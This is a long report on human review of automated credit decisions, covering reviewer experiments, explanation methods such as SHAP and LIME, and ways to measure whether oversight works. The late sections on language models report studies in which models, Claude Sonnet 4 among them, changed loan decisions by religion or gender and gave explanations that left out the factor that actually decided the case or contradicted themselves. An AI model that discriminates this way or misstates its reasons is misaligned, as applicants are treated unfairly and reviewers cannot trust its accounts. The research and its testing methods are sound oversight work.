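| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

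The bankers without AI did about as well as random picks. Those with AI did no better, because they largely ignored it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The human resources staff, who had to pick people quick at adding numbers, also did worse than the AI's recommendations.

The table may exaggerate what the bankers gave up. The researchers trained both AIs on the same 528 people and did not set aside a test group, so the AIs might have done worse with new applicants.

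The experiment was mainly about discrimination. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, yet participants followed it as often as the fair one and rated the two equally fair. Without AI, participants as a whole favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men, most clearly among male participants. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI gave no weight to nationality, but Germans who used it remained biased against Italians.

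How much participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. This is another reason to be sceptical of surveys in which firms describe their own oversight.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the JRC's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this for reviewers who have the same data as the model and cannot ask questions. The main advantage a real underwriter could have is the chance to learn something new about an applicant, which participants lacked.

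### Lenders who could overrule a model

In an earlier field experiment, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a platform that scores companies for suppliers who sell to them on credit. A neural network, a type of machine-learned model, predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers also had an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew.

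Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, and the model had little data on these companies. The researchers found no difference for listed companies or for private companies that were on social media.

The slider made late payments worse where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also had a much larger rise in orders, so some of them may have accepted more risk to win sales. A model trained only to predict late payment would count such a decision as a mistake.

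The experiment compared more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit anyway. It was also short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. But random assignment makes the main result fairly convincing for trade credit, where a supplier may learn about a customer's troubles before any credit bureau does.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied lending more like a bank's. They examined 18,490 loans that a Chinese company made to small business owners in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers, assigned at random, then spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

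The average loan earned a profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the researchers estimated it would have earned on the AI's terms. But the officers approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, with lower interest rates and longer durations, so much of the gain may come from lending more rather than from judging applicants better. In about 43% of cases, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit. The estimates assume that the AI's terms would not have changed how likely borrowers were to default, which is doubtful when the terms differ this much.

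Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same home town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on what the reviewer sees. Human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications better together than either did alone. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons contradicted each other. For example, a reviewer would have good reason to look again if the screen listed a spotless payment record as a ground for refusal.

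Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from correcting a small number of cases. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. Well-chosen overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report an experiment they ran at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they received only a large amount of information or only an explanation of the machine's output. When they received both, defaults fell compared with the machine's decisions alone, and gender gaps narrowed. These evaluators had noticed links between new details and facts they had previously overlooked.

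### Underwriters compared with machines

Automated underwriting can still outperform human underwriting. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared the two for car loans, using a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications according to their 2020 working paper. The loans underwritten by machine earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People and machines performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, so the machine's advantage came from harder cases, which a lender might be most inclined to send to a person.

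The underwriters in that experiment worked in place of the machine and did not review its output. The result still sets a high standard for review, because a lender whose underwriters predict default less well than its model will lose accuracy if they override the model using the same data.

How automated lending decisions compare with human ones can change when the economy does. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared US car-loan borrowers with credit scores just above and just below the levels at which lenders began to automate more of their decisions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two groups performed about the same. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans that people had underwritten.

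Human underwriters responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. They also discounted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, and anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries. The models had learned from years in which none of this happened. Lenders also raised interest rates on the automated loans, which made them harder to repay and may explain part of the gap.

Lenders that used both methods moved some applications to people, but not many, because their underwriters were busy and new ones took time to hire. A lender that has dismissed most of its underwriters would struggle even more to find reviewers when its model fails.

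### Earlier experiments and the wider evidence

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants worked with algorithmic risk scores in two settings, lending and the release of defendants before trial. They were members of the public with no training in either.

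*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk by Chen, reports that participants who saw the scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. A score may improve an underwriter's estimate of default risk but also make her give that risk more weight. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that such a change could shift public policy without democratic debate. At a private lender, a new score could similarly tighten lending without any manager having decided to do so.

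*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from experiments that cover many occupations. Most of the experiments used older, non-generative AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better in each experiment, the people alone or the AI alone.

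The relevant comparison depends on what the lender would otherwise do. A lender that relies on underwriters can expect a good model to help them, but if the model already outperforms the underwriters, the lender should expect to lose some accuracy, on average, by giving them the final say. Much of the law on oversight concerns lenders in this second situation.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in a newer and almost entirely separate set of 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted 1,955 results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it applies more to underwriters who use a chatbot than to those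 who review a scorecard.

The 2026 results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. A lender could apply this by leaving the prediction to the model and having the underwriter verify income or investigate a disputed debt. The researchers caution that these findings are only associations. Results also varied so much between experiments that a particular lender couldn't use either average to predict its own results.

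### Why reviewers accept errors and add new ones

Automation bias is the best-known explanation for poor review. A reviewer who has seen a model get hundreds of cases right has little reason to study the next one closely. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua models this formally, with people making less effort as the AI improves. A better AI can then produce worse results overall, because the reviewer no longer notices the mistakes that remain.

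The JRC experiment seems to contradict this. In their conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. One officer in the Chinese study expressed the same attitude, telling the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

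Working conditions may explain much of the difference. In the JRC experiment, disagreeing with the AI took one click, the same as agreeing, and no manager asked about it afterwards. At many lenders, a reviewer must give a written reason, and perhaps get a second signature, to override the AI but not to confirm its recommendation. The same person could therefore ignore the AI in the experiment and accept almost everything it recommends at work. EU law requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but a lender also needs to watch for reviewers who ignore the AI.

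Reviewers can bring their own prejudices to overrides. JRC participants who said beforehand that they preferred Italians or women chose them more often, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as without one. In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A lender therefore can't rely on individual underwriters to resist a discriminatory practice that appears to suit the business.

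Motives other than prejudice can also distort a review. In the Chinese study, officers who lagged behind on approvals had a reason to approve doubtful borrowers. Officers who shared a home town with the borrower may have been doing a favour, or may simply have trusted someone with a familiar accent.

Time pressure can affect even a reviewer who has no stake in the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value during the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, which they treated as signs of mental fatigue. They did not measure fatigue directly, and applications that arrive at those times may differ in other ways. The officers had half an hour for each interview, far longer than an underwriter who confirms hundreds of refusals a day can spend on a file.

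### Refused applicants and missing feedback

Experience does less to correct these habits than one might expect. An underwriter can learn from a default on a loan she approved, but when she confirms a refusal, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 applicants who scored 550 on the scorecard from the start of this report, a score at which about 8% default. She approves 20 and refuses 80. One or two of the 20 will probably default, and her manager may ask her about them. If her choices were no better than chance, about 74 of the 80 would have repaid, but they won't appear in any report. Nearly all the feedback she gets will therefore be a reason to be more cautious.

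Refusing those 80 people may still make commercial sense if the losses on six defaults would exceed the profit on 74 good loans. But she can't learn which of the 80 deserved an exception. Participants in the JRC interviews also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

Missing data on rejected applicants also weakens the research. The Chinese lender was not allowed to keep information on these applicants, so Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans. They argue that this does little harm because both the AI and the officer had rejected the missing applicants. That is reasonable for comparing the AI with the officer, but it does not show how many good borrowers both rejected. Costello and colleagues also point out that most lending data does not identify high-quality loans that lenders turned down.

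In the JRC experiment, every applicant decided how much to repay before the bankers made their lending decisions. The researchers could therefore calculate how much the bankers lost by ignoring the AI, which a real lender cannot do for the people it refuses. To do this, they used loans of €4.30, which had little in common with a bank's loans.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the earlier lending experiments with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight lack supporting evidence and can do harm. He reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

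His second argument is that when lawmakers assume people can review scores effectively, the presence of a reviewer creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. It also makes the vendors who sold the system and the policymakers who chose it less accountable. An underwriter might be blamed for a wrongful refusal even though she had 90 seconds to decide, could not see how the model worked, and had no part in buying it.

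Green was writing about governments, but the second argument also applies to some lending rules. It is strongest for the UK's Article 22C safeguards. A lender avoids these by meaningfully involving an underwriter, even if her review does not improve the decision. She can have the authority, knowledge and attention the test requires and still predict default less accurately than the model.

The argument is weaker against the AI Act, because a credit model with a human reviewer must still meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. A supervisor may still take too much reassurance from a weak reviewer.

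Later lending research partly answers Green's first argument, because the suppliers who used sliders, the Chinese officers who understood a borrower's lawsuit, and the underwriters who expected layoffs all had information the model lacked. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, also argues that human judgement is essential in credit decisions. It describes how front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work alongside automated models.

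Experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and Zhang support the view that better design can improve review. In both, the same kind of evaluator did better or worse depending on what the screen showed.

Together, these studies are enough to reject the claim that people can never improve on a scoring model. They do not rebut Green's second argument, because the successful reviewers worked under particular conditions that a rule merely requiring a reviewer does not create. A lender can therefore be satisfied that oversight works in general while its own oversight is ineffective.

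### What separates good review from bad

The most important factor is whether reviewers have information the model lacks. In the JRC experiment, reviewers who saw only the model's inputs did no better than chance, and the suppliers' discretion helped only with customers about whom the model had little data. Rereading the same credit file is therefore unlikely to improve the prediction.

Reviewers also need to override rarely and for a specific reason, at least when the model is accurate. Suppose a model makes the right decision in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who overrides 10 decisions, including 4 of the 5 errors, also makes 6 correct decisions wrong, leaving the lender with 7 errors instead of 5. If she had overridden only those 4 errors and 1 correct decision, 2 errors would remain. Lenders can help by stating what justifies an override, as the JRC's participants asked them to do.

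Changing officers' incentives can also help, but it can have side effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on how their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Soft information then added more value, and home-town ties and approval targets did less harm. However, algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers under greater scrutiny tried harder to show that they knew better than the AI. The researchers inferred aversion from signs such as requests for data that the AI had already processed, but officers could also make such requests out of ordinary caution.

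The value of review depends on how well the model suits current conditions. In a stable year, a lender may gain little from reviewing car loans, and its underwriters will look like a waste of money. The pandemic results suggest that it should still keep some of them and give them authority to tighten lending before the model reflects the new conditions.

### From the experiments to trained underwriters

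The results from lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments are a poor guide to how trained underwriters would perform. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online task marketplaces tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. It would be reasonable to expect professionals to do better.

Professional experience does not ensure good reviewing, however. The JRC recruited people who worked in finance, and the Chinese officers had experience at other lenders, yet the officers still reduced the estimated profit on more than four loans in ten. The professional underwriters in the car-loan experiment did worse than the machine. The reviewers' difficulties probably have more to do with the task and the incentives than with a lack of training.

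The favourable results may not carry over to consumer loans in Europe either, because they come from trade credit, Chinese small-business lending, Asian microloans and American car loans. UK and EU lenders usually have detailed bureau files on consumers, so their models use more information and their underwriters have less to add. A recent immigrant with a thin credit file is more like the suppliers' little-known customers, and an underwriter's review would probably help more there than on a file with ten years of payment records.

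None of these experiments tested a reviewer responding to an applicant's challenge. Ana's reviewer had a letter from the phone company, payslips and a chance to make enquiries. Those conditions are much closer to the successful field studies than to the JRC experiment, with its 12 pairs of strangers. On this evidence, a review after a refusal may well be more useful than a routine check before it if the reviewer asks for new information and uses it, although only people who complain get such a review.

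## What an explanation lets a reviewer check in an opaque model

A reviewer who can ask an applicant for new information still has to know what to ask about. She can see from a scorecard which items lost the applicant the most points, but for a tree model she needs software to produce an explanation. How much that explanation helps depends on what she is trying to check.

### Four separate checks

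Suppose Marek applies for an €8,000 loan. The lender's tree model puts his risk of default at 30%, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. His underwriter could check four things.

| Check | Question about Marek | What an explanation adds | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are true | Did he really miss a payment in March? | Shows which inputs are worth verifying | Documents, or a call to the firm that reported it |
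| The model ran as designed | Did the approved version produce 30% from his data? | An occasional hint of a fault | Rerunning the approved version |
| The reasons are acceptable | Should these facts count so heavily against him? | Most of the evidence, if it is faithful | Her judgement, the lender's policy and the law |
| The prediction is right | Do about 30% of people like him default? | Nothing | Repayment records of many similar borrowers |

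An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model produced the score. A faithful explanation might show that Marek's postcode raised his estimated risk, which would matter because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. It might also expose a fault. If the software had replaced his income with a zero, income would probably top the list of reasons, and an underwriter who had seen his payslips would know something was wrong.

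### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many lenders use SHAP, a feature attribution method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among players who earned it together. In lending, the players are the inputs and the payout is the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and the average.

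The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket measures how much the prediction changes when the model learns input i after those in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

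Suppose the model has only two inputs, a missed payment and heavy use of a credit card. It predicts a 10% risk when it knows neither, 16% when it knows only about Marek's missed payment, 14% when it knows only about his card use, and 30% when it knows both. With two inputs there are two orderings, so each weight is one half:

- missed payment: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 11 percentage points;
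- card use: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 9 percentage points.

The average of 10% plus 11 and 9 percentage points makes 30%, so the explanation accounts for Marek's whole score. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". They proved that, among methods that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values combine it with two other sensible properties: an absent input gets a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to give it more influence.

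"Accuracy" here means agreement with the model's output, not with what borrowers do. If only 15% of people like Marek default, the model is badly wrong, but the method still assigns 11 and 9 points to the inputs. It also assigns 11 points to the missed payment even if that payment belongs in somebody else's file.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model that was very good at ranking risky applicants above safe ones, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed default rates by about 12 percentage points on average. Shapley values for that model would still add up to its predicted probabilities, even though those probabilities were wrong.

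The two numbers also don't show how the inputs interact. The missed payment alone adds 6 points and the card use alone adds 4, but together they add 20. The method splits the extra 10 points equally, so an underwriter who sees only 11 and 9 cannot tell that half of the 20 points came from the combination.

Real models are harder to explain exactly. 20 inputs can form more than a million sets, so software usually samples some of them and often assumes that the inputs are unrelated. But income and loan size are related, so software that assumes otherwise may base part of its explanation on unrealistic applicants, such as very low earners who ask for very large loans.

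### Finding what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice has suggested this as one way for lenders to explain a refusal. The lender finds such an explanation by changing an input and rerunning the model.

Marek's four percentages are not enough for this. The 14%, for example, is an average over heavy card users who missed a payment and those who did not. Suppose 20% of applicants missed a payment, 30% use their cards heavily, and the two are unrelated. These predictions would then fit the earlier figures:

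| | Light card use | Heavy card use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 7.9% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 10% | 30% |

Without the missed payment, Marek's estimated risk would fall by 20 percentage points to 10%, and he would get the loan. An underwriter who subtracted the payment's Shapley value would expect the risk to fall by only 11 points to 19%, and might not check the payment. The Shapley values compare Marek with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares him with someone who differs only in not having missed the payment.

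The counterfactual is therefore more useful for checking inputs. It shows which corrections would reverse the decision, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running the model again. But lighter card use would also have brought the risk down to 10%, so the lender could mislead Marek with a true but selective counterfactual, as Ana's lender could have done. A model with 20 inputs can have hundreds of counterfactuals, including useless ones such as being ten years older.

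A counterfactual also describes the model, not Marek's finances. If he moved his card debt to a loan from his brother, the estimated risk might drop from 30% to 10% even though he would owe just as much. A reviewer cannot tell which estimate is right by rerunning the model.

### Different methods, different reasons

LIME, another common method, slightly varies an applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP and LIME measure different things, so their results can differ even when both work correctly. An underwriter who sees a ranked list of reasons may not know which method produced it or what the ranking means.

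Pratama and Tseng compared LIME and SHAP on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but only one of the top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. On another public dataset, of German borrowers, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of SHAP's ten most important inputs.

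Even within SHAP's explanations, income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants Pratama and Tseng examined and lowered it for the rest. Some of this variation makes sense, because an income that easily covers a small loan may not cover a large one. But it means an underwriter can't learn a general rule about how the model treats income.

A previous default on the credit file ranked 16th of 17 inputs in importance. The model relied instead on the loan's grade, an internal rating that already reflected past defaults. If the lender cited the grade as the reason for a refusal, it would describe the model accurately, but the applicant would not learn that an old default had led to the refusal. To check the reasons for a decision, an underwriter needs to know what went into each input as well as how much it counted.

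How far she can depend on an explanation also varies with the model and the data:

- *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on the German data, and found 0.79 for one tree model and 0.64 for another.
- Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, found that the consistency of SHAP values in a credit card model depended on how important the input was.
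- *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations of credit models became less stable as the data became more unbalanced. Credit data usually is unbalanced, because most borrowers repay.

Explanation software can also contain bugs. During work on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a coding mistake reversed the direction of every LIME explanation. The researchers caught it and added an automatic test that uses a model for which they already knew the right answer. A lender can run the same kind of test before its underwriters see any explanations.

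### The FCA's experiment on explaining credit decisions

A correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues tested this on 8,860 UK adults in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note for the FCA. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions made by a simple decision tree, and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals.

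In one wrongful refusal, the tree used a debt collection record that the applicant did not have. In another, it used only debt collection records to refuse someone who earned £180,000. In the third, it did not use the applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the tree, including data it did not use, and compared it with past applicants' data. The second showed only the inputs the tree used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The first column below shows results for the data list, and the others show the change in percentage points.

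| | Data list | Importance of inputs | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the false input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught overreliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explanations of the tree's logic slightly helped participants spot a false input, but made them much worse at spotting bad reasoning. They also made participants more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the tree had followed it, and stopped asking whether it made sense.

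The participants were members of the public, and trained underwriters might do better. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation is better than none. But the results give lenders reason to doubt explanations that they have judged only by asking staff whether they are helpful, because more than 90% of participants in every group found theirs helpful. These lenders would learn more from tests with known errors. The results are also a reason to show underwriters the data that the model ignored as well as the data it used.

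### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) would avoid most of these difficulties by not using opaque models for important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and the underwriter does not know which one.

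This argument is strongest against methods that build a simpler copy of the model, as LIME does around each applicant. Shapley values match the model's output for the applicant exactly, at least when the software calculates them in full. But Rudin also objects that an explanation can reproduce the right output and still misdescribe how the model produced it. This objection applies to Shapley values too, because many different models could give Marek 11 and 9 points, including some in which the two inputs do not interact.

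She also points out that people often need to combine a score with facts from outside the database. An underwriter with an opaque model can rerun it if the record of the missed payment turns out to be wrong. But if Marek has just received a permanent contract and the model has no input for that, the underwriter has to guess how much it should count. With a scorecard, the underwriter would still have to guess, but could at least see that none of the points already cover job security.

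Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth" for data organised into meaningful inputs, which includes most credit data. This matters because opaque models would still be worth their drawbacks if they predicted default much better. In 2018 Rudin, who had worked on financial risk, had not yet found an important decision that required an opaque model.

Recent results contradict this if the interpretable model is an ordinary logistic regression. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Pratama and Tseng report an AUC of 0.954 for their opaque model and 0.866 for logistic regression. Among 6,517 test applications, the opaque model rejected 40 good applicants. The logistic regression rejected 570 and also missed more defaults. Their data included the loan's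 grade and interest rate, which a lender normally sets after assessing the applicant, so the gap could be different at the application stage.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, also found that a boosted tree model clearly outperformed logistic regression on 39,239 loans from the American platform LendingClub. At the best cut-off, the tree model separated defaulters from good borrowers by 40 percentage points, compared with 29 for logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 methods in which combined models such as these gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

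Newer interpretable models seem to close much of this gap. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used SHAP to choose the 10 most useful inputs in LendingClub data, then trained interpretable models on them. These performed about as well as a boosted tree model that used nearly nine times as many inputs.

Marek's case shows how this is possible. A scorecard that gave separate points for missed payments and heavy card use, and fitted the other three groups in the table correctly, would put his risk at about 13% instead of 30%, because it would miss the effect of the combination. The lender could fix this by adding one line for applicants with both problems, and an underwriter could still read the scorecard.

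Some researchers think the remaining loss of accuracy is worth avoiding. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that added up a separate curve for each input. The paper calls this difference "a real accuracy cost" and argues that an opaque model with good explanations avoids it while losing little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

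A difference of that size can matter very little in practice. Pratama and Tseng's model beat a simpler opaque model by 0.014, which meant six more defaults caught and four fewer good applicants refused among the 6,517. The lender's costs fell by less than 2%. At a lender with a million applications a year, however, the same proportions would mean about 920 more defaults caught and 610 fewer good applicants refused.

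Rudin's claim therefore looks too strong for traditional scorecards but reasonable for the best interpretable models. A lender should build one of these first and adopt an opaque model only if its better performance justifies the weaker review. SCHUFA's move from about 250 criteria to 12 suggests that even a large bureau can make a simple score work commercially. However, a readable model does not guarantee good review, since the participants in the FCA experiment who could read the exact rule were the worst at noticing that it was bad.

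### Testing many cases instead of understanding one

A lender could argue that nobody needs to understand Marek's score if the model works well for thousands of people, and this is right as far as accuracy is concerned. Whether Marek defaults would reveal almost nothing, since a 30% risk means that he will probably repay. But if the model gives 200 borrowers a 30% risk, about 60 should default, and the number would usually fall between 47 and 73, allowing for chance. If 100 default, the model is wrong about this group, even if the reasons given for its scores look sensible.

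Marek's lender has no repayment records for applicants it refuses, so it would have to approve some risky applicants as an experiment or obtain data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

Testing many cases can also reveal unacceptable reasons that no single file would show. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models approve or reject 2,500 invented loan applications. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time and compared the decisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points.

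The researchers caution that changing a sentence may alter more than the intended characteristic, and that not every shift is discrimination. A lender that found a shift would still have to investigate its cause.

Outcome testing does not help with the first check, because a model can predict default rates perfectly and still refuse Marek over someone else's missed payment. The applicant's legal right to an explanation doesn't depend on how well the model performs overall. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, considers explanation methods legally necessary but insufficient without genuine oversight and a right to challenge the decision.

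### Reasons written by a language model

Underwriters and applicants may find a list of Shapley values hard to use, so a lender might have a large language model turn it into prose. The prose will usually sound plausible, but *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) stresses that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful.

Language models are good at copying reasons that someone else has calculated. Geng and colleagues gave three commercial models the correct ranking of a credit model's inputs and asked them to return it as a list. In 3,000 attempts, the only mistake was one wrong name. The models did much worse when they had to work out the four most important of 24 inputs themselves. On average they found between 6% and 23% of the four, while random picks would find about 17%. Two worked examples raised the range to 18% to 52%.

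Writing prose leaves more room for error than copying a list. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main factors behind the refusal of an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The language model's explanation attributed the refusal to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although SHAP and LIME together indicated that all three had lowered the risk. It omitted the size of the loan, which was the biggest factor.

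This was a single case with a very small model, so it can't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng's proposed remedy would work with any model. Software checks that every factor in the text was on the list, that its direction is correct and that the biggest factor appears. If the text fails, the lender sends a standard template instead.

If a language model assesses the applicant directly, the lender has no ready list to check the model's reasons against. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for four small language models on three financial tasks, including loan repayment. They also asked the models whether each input had a positive, negative or neutral effect. The answers matched the SHAP values 25% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

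Other explanations leave out a factor that changed the decision. When the mention of religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision in the loan experiment, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the model's responses. For one pair of applications with identical finances, its responses described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one application and acceptable in the other.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models to make predictions about people, such as whether someone had heart disease or earned more than $50,000, and to explain their answers. Five other models then tried to predict what each model would say about a similar person. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. However, 5%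 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

These findings are compatible, because a language model's reasons can be informative on average and still be wrong about the applicant an underwriter is assessing. All the models in these experiments are now at least a generation old, but newer ones may have the same problem, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models they tested.

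A lender that uses a language model to assess applicants should treat the model's explanations as suggestions to verify. The underwriter can remove the fact cited in the explanation, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. The instructions should stay the same in both runs, including any request for an explanation, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its decision may change that decision.

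## Measuring whether human review works

An underwriter can test one of a model's reasons by rerunning the application, but her employer needs a different test to find out whether its underwriters catch the model's mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring that oversight exists does not prove that it takes place. It recommends checking how often reviewers correct the system, what reasons they give and how long they take. It also recommends reading individual cases, because a high correction rate is not necessarily good.

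### Deciding what counts as a mistake

A lender first has to define a wrong refusal. It is more useful to call a refusal wrong if the applicant would have met the lender's own standards had the lender known the true facts than to call it wrong whenever the applicant would have repaid. About 92% of applicants who score 550 repay, so the second definition would make most refusals near the cut-off wrong. By the first definition, Ana's refusal was wrong because she never owed the phone bill. An applicant who scored 550 on a correct file, with nothing else in his favour, was rightly refused, even though he would probably have repaid.

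### A month of 2,000 refusals

Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 applicants a month, 160 of them wrongly, and underwriters review every refusal before it takes effect. They reverse 64 of the wrong refusals and 92 of the 1,840 correct ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | All reversals ÷ all reviewed refusals | 156 ÷ 2,000 = 7.8% |
| Catch rate | Wrong refusals reversed ÷ all wrong refusals | 64 ÷ 160 = 40% |
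| False reversal rate | Right refusals reversed ÷ all right refusals | 92 ÷ 1,840 = 5% |
| Time per case | Total review time ÷ all reviewed refusals | 333 hours ÷ 2,000 = 10 minutes |

The override rate is the easiest of these to calculate, because the lender only has to count reversals, but it is also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show whether reviewers reversed the right refusals. Perfect reviewers would reverse exactly the 160 wrong refusals, for an override rate of 8%. A rate of 7.8% is close to that, but reviewers who reversed 156 refusals at random would have the same rate.

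| | No review | Random reversals | This lender's team | A better team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reversals | 0 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 12 | 64 | 120 |
| Right refusals reversed | 0 | 144 | 92 | 36 |
| Mistakes that remain | 160 | 292 | 188 | 76 |

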